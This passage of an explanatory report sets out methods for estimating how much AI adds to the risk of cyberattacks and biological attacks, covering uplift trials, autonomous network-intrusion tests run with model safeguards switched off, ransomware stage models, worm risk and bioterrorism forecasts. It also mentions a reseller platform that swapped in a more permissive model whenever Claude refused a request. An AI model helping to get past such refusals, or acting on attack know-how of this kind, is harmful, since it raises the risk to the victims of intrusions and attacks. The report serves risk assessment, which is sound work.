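The comparison group could not use any language model, so the trial estimates the effect of losing all of them. It may exaggerate that effect, because someone who relies on AI every day may do worse on the first day without it than someone who has always worked by hand. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year. The trial is therefore better evidence about a sudden loss of AI than about a world in which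 AI never existed.

AI also made people less careful about which computers they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI attacked or scanned systems they did not have permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. Criminals have no permitted area to stay within, but attacking or scanning extra systems could make their intrusions easier to notice. The trial scored what people found, not whether a defender would have caught them.

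### Why tests of AI alone do not measure uplift

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack simulated networks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

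This is strong evidence of what the models can do, but the success rates contain no information about P0. If anyone who set such a model to work on a similar real network would succeed 90% of the time, the attributable fraction would be 17% for a specialist team that would have succeeded 75% of the time by hand, and 99% for a novice who would have succeeded 1% of the time. The specialists might benefit mainly by finishing in a day instead of a month, which the attributable fraction doesn't measure.

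Comparing two models comes closer to measuring uplift, but only for a person who does nothing except start the model. If that person would otherwise have used GPT-5.6 Sol, P0 is GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. P0 is different for anyone with hacking skills or other tools.

The success rate of a model working alone may not be a good estimate of P1 either, because people can improve on its work or spoil it. Yu and colleagues ran their AI once without a human. It scored 76 points, above the average of 66 for the 20 people who used it, but it did not reach the internal network, which 13 of them did. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices using them. A test of AI alone can therefore make AI-assisted attackers look either more or less capable than they are.

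Such tests are useful for judging when a trial has gone out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended. By December, two models had beaten a much better defended one. The two biology studies used models from mid-2025, and the laboratory trial appeared six months after its last session. Their results may well understate how much current models help, but finding out how much more useful models have become in a laboratory would require a new trial, because hacking tests don't measure that.

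### From volunteers to attackers

Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but the participants may still differ from real attackers. The laboratory volunteers were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. If AI helps novices and experts to different degrees, the overall risk ratio depends on how many of each took part.

If trial participants and real attackers differ in skill, analysts can correct for the difference when they know the success rates at each skill level. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 2% to 8% and experts' from 40% to 50%, and a trial includes equal numbers of both. The trial's success rate is then 21% without AI (P0) and 29% with it (P1), so the attributable fraction is 28%. If nine in ten real attackers are novices, P0 is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or 5.8%, P1 is 12.2%, and the attributable fraction is 52%. This correction works only for characteristics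 that the researchers measured and kinds of people who took part, so analysts cannot use it to estimate how much AI helps ransomware gangs if none were in the trial.

Differences in motivation are harder to correct for. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants in the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for doing well. A criminal may try harder, but may also avoid commercial AI services for fear of being reported. Trials also ask everyone to make an attempt, so they miss people who would try an attack only because AI made it seem possible.

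The time allowed can also change the risk ratio. If people have a 5% chance of finishing in any month without AI and a 10% chance with it, then after two months 9.8% will have finished without AI and 19% with it, a ratio of 1.9. After two years, the figures are 71% and 92%, and the ratio is only 1.3. An eight-week trial would therefore exaggerate AI's effect on the final success rate of attackers who keep trying for two years. A short trial could instead understate the effect if AI helps people past an early obstacle but they need many more months to finish. The laboratory results don't rule this out, because participants with AI made more progress but did not finish more often.

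Attackers may also have different resources from the volunteers. In the laboratory trial, both groups could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone. An attacker with a knowledgeable friend would have a higher P0, and AI might add little to the friend's advice. But the volunteers had no AI tools designed for biology, and an attacker who had them might get more help from AI than the volunteers did.

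The trial tasks also leave out parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they tested the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project. Even if AI helped a lot with these tasks, that would not show that a novice could find the equipment, avoid attention and finish the project.

Risk modellers often use a trial result as an input for one step of an attack. This requires an assumption about what happens to people who pass that step only because they had AI. For example, out of 1,000 attackers, 50 might pass a technical step without AI and 180 with it. If half of those who pass go on to succeed, with or without AI, then AI raises the number of successful attacks from 25 to 90. The risk ratio for the whole attack is then 3.6, the same as for the step.

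But the extra 130 may be less able than the original 50. If only a tenth of them succeed, AI adds 13 successful attacks to the original 25. The risk ratio for the whole attack is then 1.5, and the attributable fraction falls from 72% to 34%. Researchers could test this with harmless tasks by letting everyone who passes the first stage continue to the next, and checking whether those who had AI do worse there.

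## Building the estimate from the steps of an attack

Trials measure AI's effect on one part of an attack, but governments and insurers usually want to know its effect on the total harm. To estimate that, analysts can split an attack into parts, estimate each part with and without AI, and multiply the results. Engineers assess nuclear reactors in much the same way. SaferAI, a research organisation that wants to apply the method to AI, describes the method's history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The first such study of reactors, in 1975, drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed most to the risk of an accident, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979.

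### Dividing an increase among its causes

As before, expected harm is the number of attempts times their probability of success times the harm per success. In this invented example, all three rise when attackers have AI:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
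| Expected harm a year | $10 million | $24 million | 2.4 |

AI adds $14 million a year to expected harm. The amount due to the higher success rate depends on the order in which the factors change. If the success rate changes first, it adds $6 million, raising expected harm from $10 million to $16 million. If it changes last, it adds $9 million, raising expected harm from $15 million to $24 million.

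The Shapley value is a factor's average contribution across all the orders in which the factors could change, so there is no need to choose one order. Three factors can change in six different orders. On average, the extra attempts add $2.95 million, the higher success rate adds $7.45 million and the greater harm per success adds $3.60 million, for a total of $14 million.

The calculation is simpler with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.25 are 0.182, 0.470 and 0.223, and they add up to 0.875, the logarithm of 2.4. Each factor contributes the same amount whatever the order, so its Shapley value is its own logarithm. Attempts account for about 21% of the rise, the success rate for 54% and harm per success for 25%. Splitting the success rate into ten stages would leave the other two shares unchanged, but would change them if the calculation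 were done in dollars.

These shares divide up the increase, but they can't be used to predict how much a countermeasure would reduce harm. If companies brought the success rate back down to 5% and nothing else changed, expected harm would fall by $9 million, or 64% of what AI had added.

In practice, other things would probably change. In the example, the expected harm per attempt doubles from $10,000 to $20,000, and the criminals' expected takings probably rise too. That might attract far more than 200 extra attempts, or persuade companies to spend more on defence. The formula doesn't include either reaction, so the analyst has to allow for them in the numbers that go into it.

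### How the stages of an intrusion combine

Analysts can break the probability of success down further. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled ransomware attacks on small companies by ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. They assumed that the gangs always complete their preparations, and estimated the chance of passing each later stage without AI:

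| Stage | Chance of passing it | Attempts left out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 1,200 |
| Run their own programs | 50% | 600 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 420 |
| Find the important systems and data | 85% | 357 |
| Spread to other computers | 65% | 232 |
| Gather the data | 90% | 209 |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 188 |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 160 |
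| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 128 |

The overall probability of success is 128/2,000, or 6.4%. At about $0.8 million per success, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

Multiplying the percentages works because each one applies only to attempts that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying averages over all attackers would give the wrong answer. Suppose half the attackers are experts who pass each of two stages 90% of the time, and half are novices who pass each 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at both stages, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The true share that passes both is 41%, because nine in ten of the attackers who reach the second stage are experts.

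Small improvements compound over many stages. If AI raised each percentage in the table by a tenth of its value, the overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to 15%. But no stage can go above 100%, so AI can add little where attackers already do well. Making only the second stage certain would double the overall success rate, which is more than the 1.8-fold increase from making all of the last four stages certain.

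The difference is greater when one stage is very hard. A novice who has an 80% chance at each of five stages and a 1% chance at a sixth will succeed 0.33% of the time. Perfect help with the five easier stages would raise that to 1%. Help that only raised the sixth stage from 1% to 20% would raise it to 6.6%. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

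#### Alternative routes and levels of access

Attackers may have more than one way past a stage. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues let attackers get into a network by either phishing or exploiting a software flaw:

Chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

If phishing works 30% of the time and another route works 40% of the time, attackers who try both get in 58% of the time. If AI doubles phishing's success rate to 60%, they get in 76% of the time, an increase of less than a third. AI's help with phishing matters less because attackers have another way in. This calculation assumes that the two routes' chances of success are unrelated, but a company that is careless about defending one is often careless about the other.

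Anterola and colleagues also adjust the harm for how a developer releases a model. They assign a value of 1 to access through a public service, a lower value to restricted access, and a value that may be higher than 1 to published weights. In the earlier example, if restricted access had a value of 0.2, AI would add $2.8 million instead of $14 million. The adjustment must apply only to the added harm. Applying it to the full $24 million would give $4.8 million, which is less than the harm expected without any AI.

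Anterola and colleagues make clear that all the attack volumes, success probabilities and release values in this model are illustrative assumptions. The model's structure is useful for working out which data to collect, but its results are not evidence of how much harm AI causes.

### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray and colleagues made a more serious attempt to estimate the inputs. They built nine models, whose attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a leading state's top hacking unit that steals weapons designs. The others cover very small groups that steal data or sell stolen passwords, gangs that overload websites or use ransomware against small or large companies, and state-level teams that sabotage small or large electricity networks. They left out scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so their results don't show how often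 AI matters across all attacks.

The estimates without AI came from court cases, surveys and security companies' reports, mostly from the previous two or three years. An outside expert reviewed each model. Data on failed attacks was especially scarce. Three calculations of how many attacks a ransomware gang attempts each year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They got the 350 by dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%. That calculation implies about 35 successes a year for a gang of ten, but 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate produce only 13, so the baseline may be too low.

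#### From test scores to attacks

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the problems by difficulty and asked experts what each number in the risk model would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every problem up to a certain point in the ranking. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its score to look up the estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

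But the link between the tests and real attacks is loose. The researchers linked Cybench scores to the chance that a victim pays a ransom, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, though they acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this.

Models also don't solve problems in order of difficulty. In the best published result on BountyBench at the time, a model found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, and treated the model as able to solve the first 14 problems, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. The estimators therefore considered an imaginary AI that could solve 12 easier problems the real model had failed, but not the three hardest problems the real model had solved.

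#### Human and AI estimators

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small companies. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a meeting run by experienced forecasters and revised their estimates. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for this scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

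They compared the two methods on the scenario the humans had assessed. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the risk model multiplies these estimates together, the humans' estimates of the total increase were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's answers also varied less than the humans' did. This could be real agreement, but Claude playing five roles is unlikely to produce as much variety as five people would.

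The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### What the nine models found

The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the amateur's invoice fraud, because AI can research victims and write personalised emails. An AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks would raise the totals further. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the second case is probably the better guide to the AI of late 2026.

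Expected harm fell in two scenarios with the AI of 2025: state espionage, and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI's mistakes could slow skilled attackers down. But Murray and colleagues also found a fault in the method. Claude often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the one in the baseline, which lowers the average. For quantities, they calculated the average as:

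Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely value without AI is 10, in a range of 5 to 75, the average is 20. If the estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 16, the average is 12. The average has fallen by 40% even though the most likely value has risen by 20%. The apparent reductions may therefore have little to do with AI.

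#### How uncertain the totals are

To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picked a value for each factor from within its range and multiplied them. Using Claude's estimates, 100,000 repetitions gave these annual totals for ransomware against small companies:

| | 5% of totals are below | Most likely total | 5% of totals are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
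| AI that solves every benchmark problem | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the $102 million calculated earlier were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't mean that the AI of 2025 added almost nothing. The $102 million is the product of the most likely values without AI. The same calculation with AI gives about $260 million, or 2.5 times as much. The $103 million is the most likely total in the simulation, which is lower because most combinations include a low value for at least one stage. Murray and colleagues compared average totals instead.

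The better AI may add to the total even though the two ranges in the table overlap almost completely. Much of the uncertainty is about inputs such as the number of gangs, which affect both totals. If there are really 50 gangs instead of ten, each total is five times as large, but their ratio stays the same. Analysts can therefore calculate the totals with and without AI for each combination of values, and take the ratio each time. Murray and colleagues instead divided every total by the average baseline, so their published ranges include some uncertainty that would otherwise cancel out.

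#### No single factor stands out

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values on a log scale to divide the changes among four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the harm per success. No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. A factor that contributed a lot in one scenario often contributed little in another, or fell. The only consistent result was that attempts per attacker never contributed most. One reason Claude gave was that criminals who attack more often are more likely to be arrested.

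AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It tended to help most with the attack stages of running malicious programs, causing the final damage and getting into the network, though not in every scenario.

This is a reason not to judge AI's effect from a single factor, such as the success rate. It's weaker evidence about how the factors actually compare, because nearly all the inputs came from Claude, which gave lower estimates for quantities than the humans did. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

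Their models also assume that attackers have full access to AI with no effective safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new measures. The results therefore estimate how much AI could contribute if every attacker in a scenario used it freely, which is probably more than it has contributed to real attacks so far.

Attacks that would never happen without AI pose a further difficulty. If no novice would otherwise try to sabotage a uranium plant, the harm without AI is zero, and no multiplier can describe the increase. The analyst has to estimate the number of attempts directly, with no past cases to go on.

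### How much cybercrime there is to begin with

An AI company may want to know whether its model could add more than, say, $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To convert a percentage increase into dollars, it needs a figure for the existing cost. Published estimates run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 of them for the research centre GovAI and put the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

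About $200 billion of this is individuals' direct losses, another $200 billion is businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion is spending on defence. The researchers estimated the losses by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. They left out costs that are harder to measure, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

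With such a wide interval, the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm:

| Actual cost a year | Amount added by a 20% rise | Rise needed to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | 10% |

A 20% increase might therefore be far below the company's limit or twice that limit. This uncertainty is in addition to any doubt about the 20% figure itself.

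The $500 billion figure also can't show how much AI has added so far. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such data would not directly show gradual increases due to AI, because victims report only some crimes and definitions keep changing.

Analysts should also be careful about treating the $500 billion as the cost without AI, because it estimates the current cost and criminals already use AI. If AI accounted for 5% of it, the cost without AI would be $475 billion. That correction is small compared with the width of the interval, but it will grow if AI's share does.

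Single scenarios are tiny compared with the $500 billion total. The $102 million for ransomware against small companies is about 0.02% of it, so even a tenfold increase would not be visible. Adding up the estimates from Murray and colleagues' nine models wouldn't give a worldwide figure, because each model covers a narrow type of attack.

### Computer worms

Some of the possible harm comes from attacks so rare that an ordinary year has none. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied programs that spread by themselves between computers and destroy or lock data. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worse versions of either might have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, could have done more damage without the accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours.

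Both worms relied on powerful tools that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit software flaws. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. It suggests that the main bottleneck is developing what they call "elite exploits", which work on widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and need no action by the victim.

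They then asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters in each round to compare two situations. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, using published models without safeguards. The risk model combined how many attackers could release a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. It implied that AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.

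Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. In the second situation, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

Expected damage of this kind depends heavily on the least likely outcomes. Suppose that in one year there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion worm, a 1% chance of a $10 billion worm and a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion worm. These contribute $50 million, $100 million and $200 million to the expected damage, so more than half of it comes from the $100 billion worm, which is expected once in 500 years. Nobody has enough data to check whether the chance of that worm is 0.2% or 0.05%, so Halstead and Righetti describe their estimates as guides to the order of magnitude.

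The estimates also apply only if AI gives hackers this ability. In the survey, which took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the experts' median forecast for when AI would reach this level was 2031, and the forecasters' was 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote, they did not think AI had met the condition, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public. But they could not rule out that such a version would meet it.

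### Whether to ask experts about the steps or the total

The worm study collected estimates of both the parts of the risk and the total, but modellers disagree about which is better to estimate. In a discussion below SaferAI's post, one critic argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly. They could then account for effects that a model multiplying fixed numbers can miss: more criminals will join in if attacks become profitable, defenders will respond to heavy losses, and the easiest targets may run out.

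SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. If experts estimate only a total, it's also hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or have different scenarios in mind. The critic doubted that easier agreement was an advantage, since experts could agree on every step and still reject how the modellers had combined them.

Both arguments have merit, so it makes sense to produce both estimates, as SaferAI says it would like to. If the two totals differ widely, the experts can look for what the model has left out. But similar totals don't strongly confirm the estimate when the same people produced both. Halstead and Righetti's respondents had also all read an earlier version of the report, which may have pushed their answers in the same direction.

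Asking the same experts for P0 and P1 creates a similar problem. If experts believe AI doubles an attacker's chances, they will give a P1 twice as high as P0, and the model's risk ratio will be 2. Running the simulation 100,000 times shows how the experts' beliefs combine, but adds no evidence that the beliefs are right. Murray and colleagues took P0 mainly from past data, which helps, but their estimators saw it before giving P1, so the difference between the two was still a matter of opinion.

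One remedy is to randomly assign each expert to estimate either P0 or P1, without seeing the other group's answers. This takes many experts, because one small group might happen to be more pessimistic than the other. Researchers can also ask both groups some questions with known answers and give more weight to the estimates of experts who do well on them.

### Checking the model against real attacks

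One advantage of a model that makes numerical predictions over a vague warning is that the model can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the yearly figures show no rise, the modellers know they have to review the model.

Smaller effects are harder to check, and real attacks directly test only the prediction of what happens with AI. The example at the start of this section predicts 96 successful attacks a year with AI (8% of 1,200) and 50 without it. If investigators count 96, the first prediction was right, but the count would fit equally well with another model that predicts 96 with AI and 80 without it. Only separate evidence about P0 could distinguish the two models.

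A wide range also makes a model easy to confirm. Almost any plausible total for ransomware against small companies would fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion. Predicting individual stages would be a stricter test, for instance predicting that the share of intruders who gain administrator privileges will rise from 70% to 76%. Companies that record how far each intruder got could check such a prediction within a year or two. The modellers would need to publish their predictions beforehand so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

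Murray and colleagues checked their baseline against outside figures. Their ransomware model implies that each gang member takes in about $210,000 a year in ransom before costs, which they considered plausible. If everyone in the ransomware business earned at that rate, victims would pay about $600 million a year worldwide, compared with the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis estimated for 2024. The two totals are close enough to suggest that the baseline for ransom payments is of the right order of magnitude, but the comparison doesn't test the estimate of how much AI adds.

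## Biological incidents, where there are almost no cases to count

Biological attacks have been so few, and mostly so small, that analysts have almost no data to check a model against, whereas they can check a ransomware model against what gangs earn. Estimates of how much AI has added to the biological danger therefore have to rely on old cases, foiled plots, forecasts and assumptions about who might attack.

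### Attacks before AI

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to test a plan for keeping voters at home during a county election. The outbreak made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, with no known deaths. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the attack killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space, even though the cult had recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government.

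The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. Plots are more common. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving the poison ricin alone. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude, impure preparations.

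This history suggests that P0 for a mass-casualty attack is low, even for a rich and determined group. It is weaker evidence about trained specialists with access to a secure laboratory, since only the anthrax letters came from someone like that.

### Cases involving AI since 2023

As of early December 2026, no completed biological attack with documented AI use had come to light. The nearest case is a foiled plot in India. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor at a toll plaza in November 2025, according to the Deccan Chronicle. News On AIR (2026) reports that federal investigators later charged the doctor and two other people with planning to poison the public with ricin, under the guidance of handlers linked to Islamic State. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. (The newspaper dates the arrest to August,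 the kind of discrepancy that can make a database count one plot twice.)

The evidence of exposure is fairly good, although it comes from one official's statement. There is only weak evidence that AI made a difference. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the doctor had asked for information that was already online. The company has an obvious interest in that answer, but earlier cases support it. Bergen lists militants who tried to make ricin in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018, before chatbots could have helped them. The doctor also had medical training and foreign handlers. P1 may have been low too, since none of the militants on Bergen's list managed to use the poison.

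By contrast, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines the arrest with tests in which experts got chatbots to describe attacks, and calls AI's role in these events "pivotal". Neither the tests nor the arrest shows what the doctor would have done without AI.

Ricin cases also continue to appear without any public finding about AI use. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports one such indictment. Until investigators say whether the accused used AI, an analyst should record the case as "not established".

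There is better evidence of AI use in conventional attacks. Chat records show that the main suspect in the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, researched explosives with an AI program, according to CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). Bergen also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Terrorists are therefore willing to use AI, but these cases give no figure for how much it would help with a biological attack.

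Anthropic has described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. It did not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help. In another, a reseller's platform substituted a competitor's more permissive model for Claude when Claude would refuse a request. These cases show that professional scientists have used AI for such research, but none involved an attack to which AI could have contributed.

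### What a few quiet years can show

Suppose that without AI, a serious biological attack would happen once in 50 years on average, and that none has happened in the three years since attackers got access to capable AI. If attacks occur independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of three years without one is e^(−3r). The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which three quiet years would have only a 5% chance:

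e^(−3r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/3 = 1 attack a year

That limit is 50 times the assumed rate without AI, so it can't show whether AI has doubled the rate to one attack in 25 years. The chance of three years without an attack is 94% at the original rate and 89% at the doubled one. It would take about 75 years without an attack to bring the upper limit down to one in 25 years.

Even with small attacks included, there are too few cases to reliably detect a doubling of the rate over three years. If "a few dozen" since 1970 means 36, a typical three-year period has about two. Doubling the rate would raise that to about four, but an unchanged rate would also produce four or more in about one three-year period in seven. The broader class also includes attacks as different as contaminating salad bars and mailing anthrax, and AI may not affect both equally.

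#### How much the starting belief decides

An analyst can combine the record with a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the record. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the prior odds that AI doubled the rate by a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the observation at the doubled rate divided by its probability at the original rate. For three years with no attacks, it is 0.89/0.94, or 0.94. For three years with exactly one attack, it is 1.88.

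| Prior probability that AI doubled the rate | After three years with no attack | After three years with one attack | Probability that AI was necessary to that attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 48% | 65% | 33% |
| 90% | 89% | 94% | 47% |

The last column is half of the one before it because, if AI doubled the rate of attacks, half of them would not have happened without AI. This assumes that AI never prevents an attack and that the analyst doesn't yet know whether these attackers used AI.

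Three years without an attack barely change the sceptic's or the pessimist's estimate. Even an actual attack would leave the sceptic at 9% and the pessimist at 47%, with most of that difference due to their prior beliefs. Details of the attack, such as the attackers' training and chat logs, could bring the two estimates much closer together than the number of attacks does.

#### Foiled plots

There are more plots than attacks, so plots allow slightly tighter limits. If 40 similar ricin plots all ended without mass casualties, the 95% upper limit on the share of such plots that would cause mass casualties is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7%. Nearly all of these plots came before generative AI, so 7% is a limit on P0. For P1 there is one documented plot, in Gujarat, and a single failure gives an upper limit of 95%.

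The sample of foiled plots is also biased, because police are more likely to catch careless plotters. Police often learn about AI use by searching a suspect's devices, so they may miss AI use by plotters they never find. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will have used them too, whether or not the chatbots helped with the plot.

### Expert forecasts

With so few cases, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists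 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Treating these figures as P0 and P1 gives a risk ratio of 5 and an attributable fraction of 80%. However, the experts gave the 0.3% for 2028 with whatever AI they expected to exist by then, so it doesn't describe a world without AI. A world in which models match top virologists would probably also have better biological software and cheaper laboratory automation, which may explain some of the increase. The experts also underestimated the pace of AI, as most expected models to pass the virology test only after 2030, but one had already passed it.

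Parry, Williams and colleagues later tested whether forecasters would change their minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%.

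The participants also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, given the trial's size and its older models.

They then considered how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models:

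| Hypothetical share of novices who succeed with AI | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If laboratory success were five times as high, the forecast risk would slightly more than double. This is plausible because some outbreaks would come from accidents or from experts who need no help.

Participants disagreed about the overall level of risk by far more than any of these changes. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was narrower in the second round, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group. Counting outbreaks is unlikely to show soon which estimates were right, because even a risk of 1.5% a year means about one outbreak every 67 years.

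### Counting the people who could and would attack

A threat model lets experts disagree about one assumption at a time. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths that one person, or a group of up to five, starts deliberately. In outline:

Annual risk ≈ people able to make a virus without being stopped × share of them who try in a year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

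Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI lets a further 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people plan an attack.

| | Baseline | With these AI abilities |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual risk | 0.15% | 1.0% |
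| 90% range for the annual risk | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The attributable fraction is 1 − 0.15/1.0, or 85%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, which implies 83%. Both figures depend on AI having the abilities Righetti describes. The 2025 laboratory trial found nothing close to those abilities, so neither figure estimates AI's contribution so far. The model also leaves out states and larger groups, which may gain in other ways.

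#### Why motive limits the risk

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the added people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are less likely to try. The baseline figures imply that roughly one capable person in 12 million makes an attempt in a given year.

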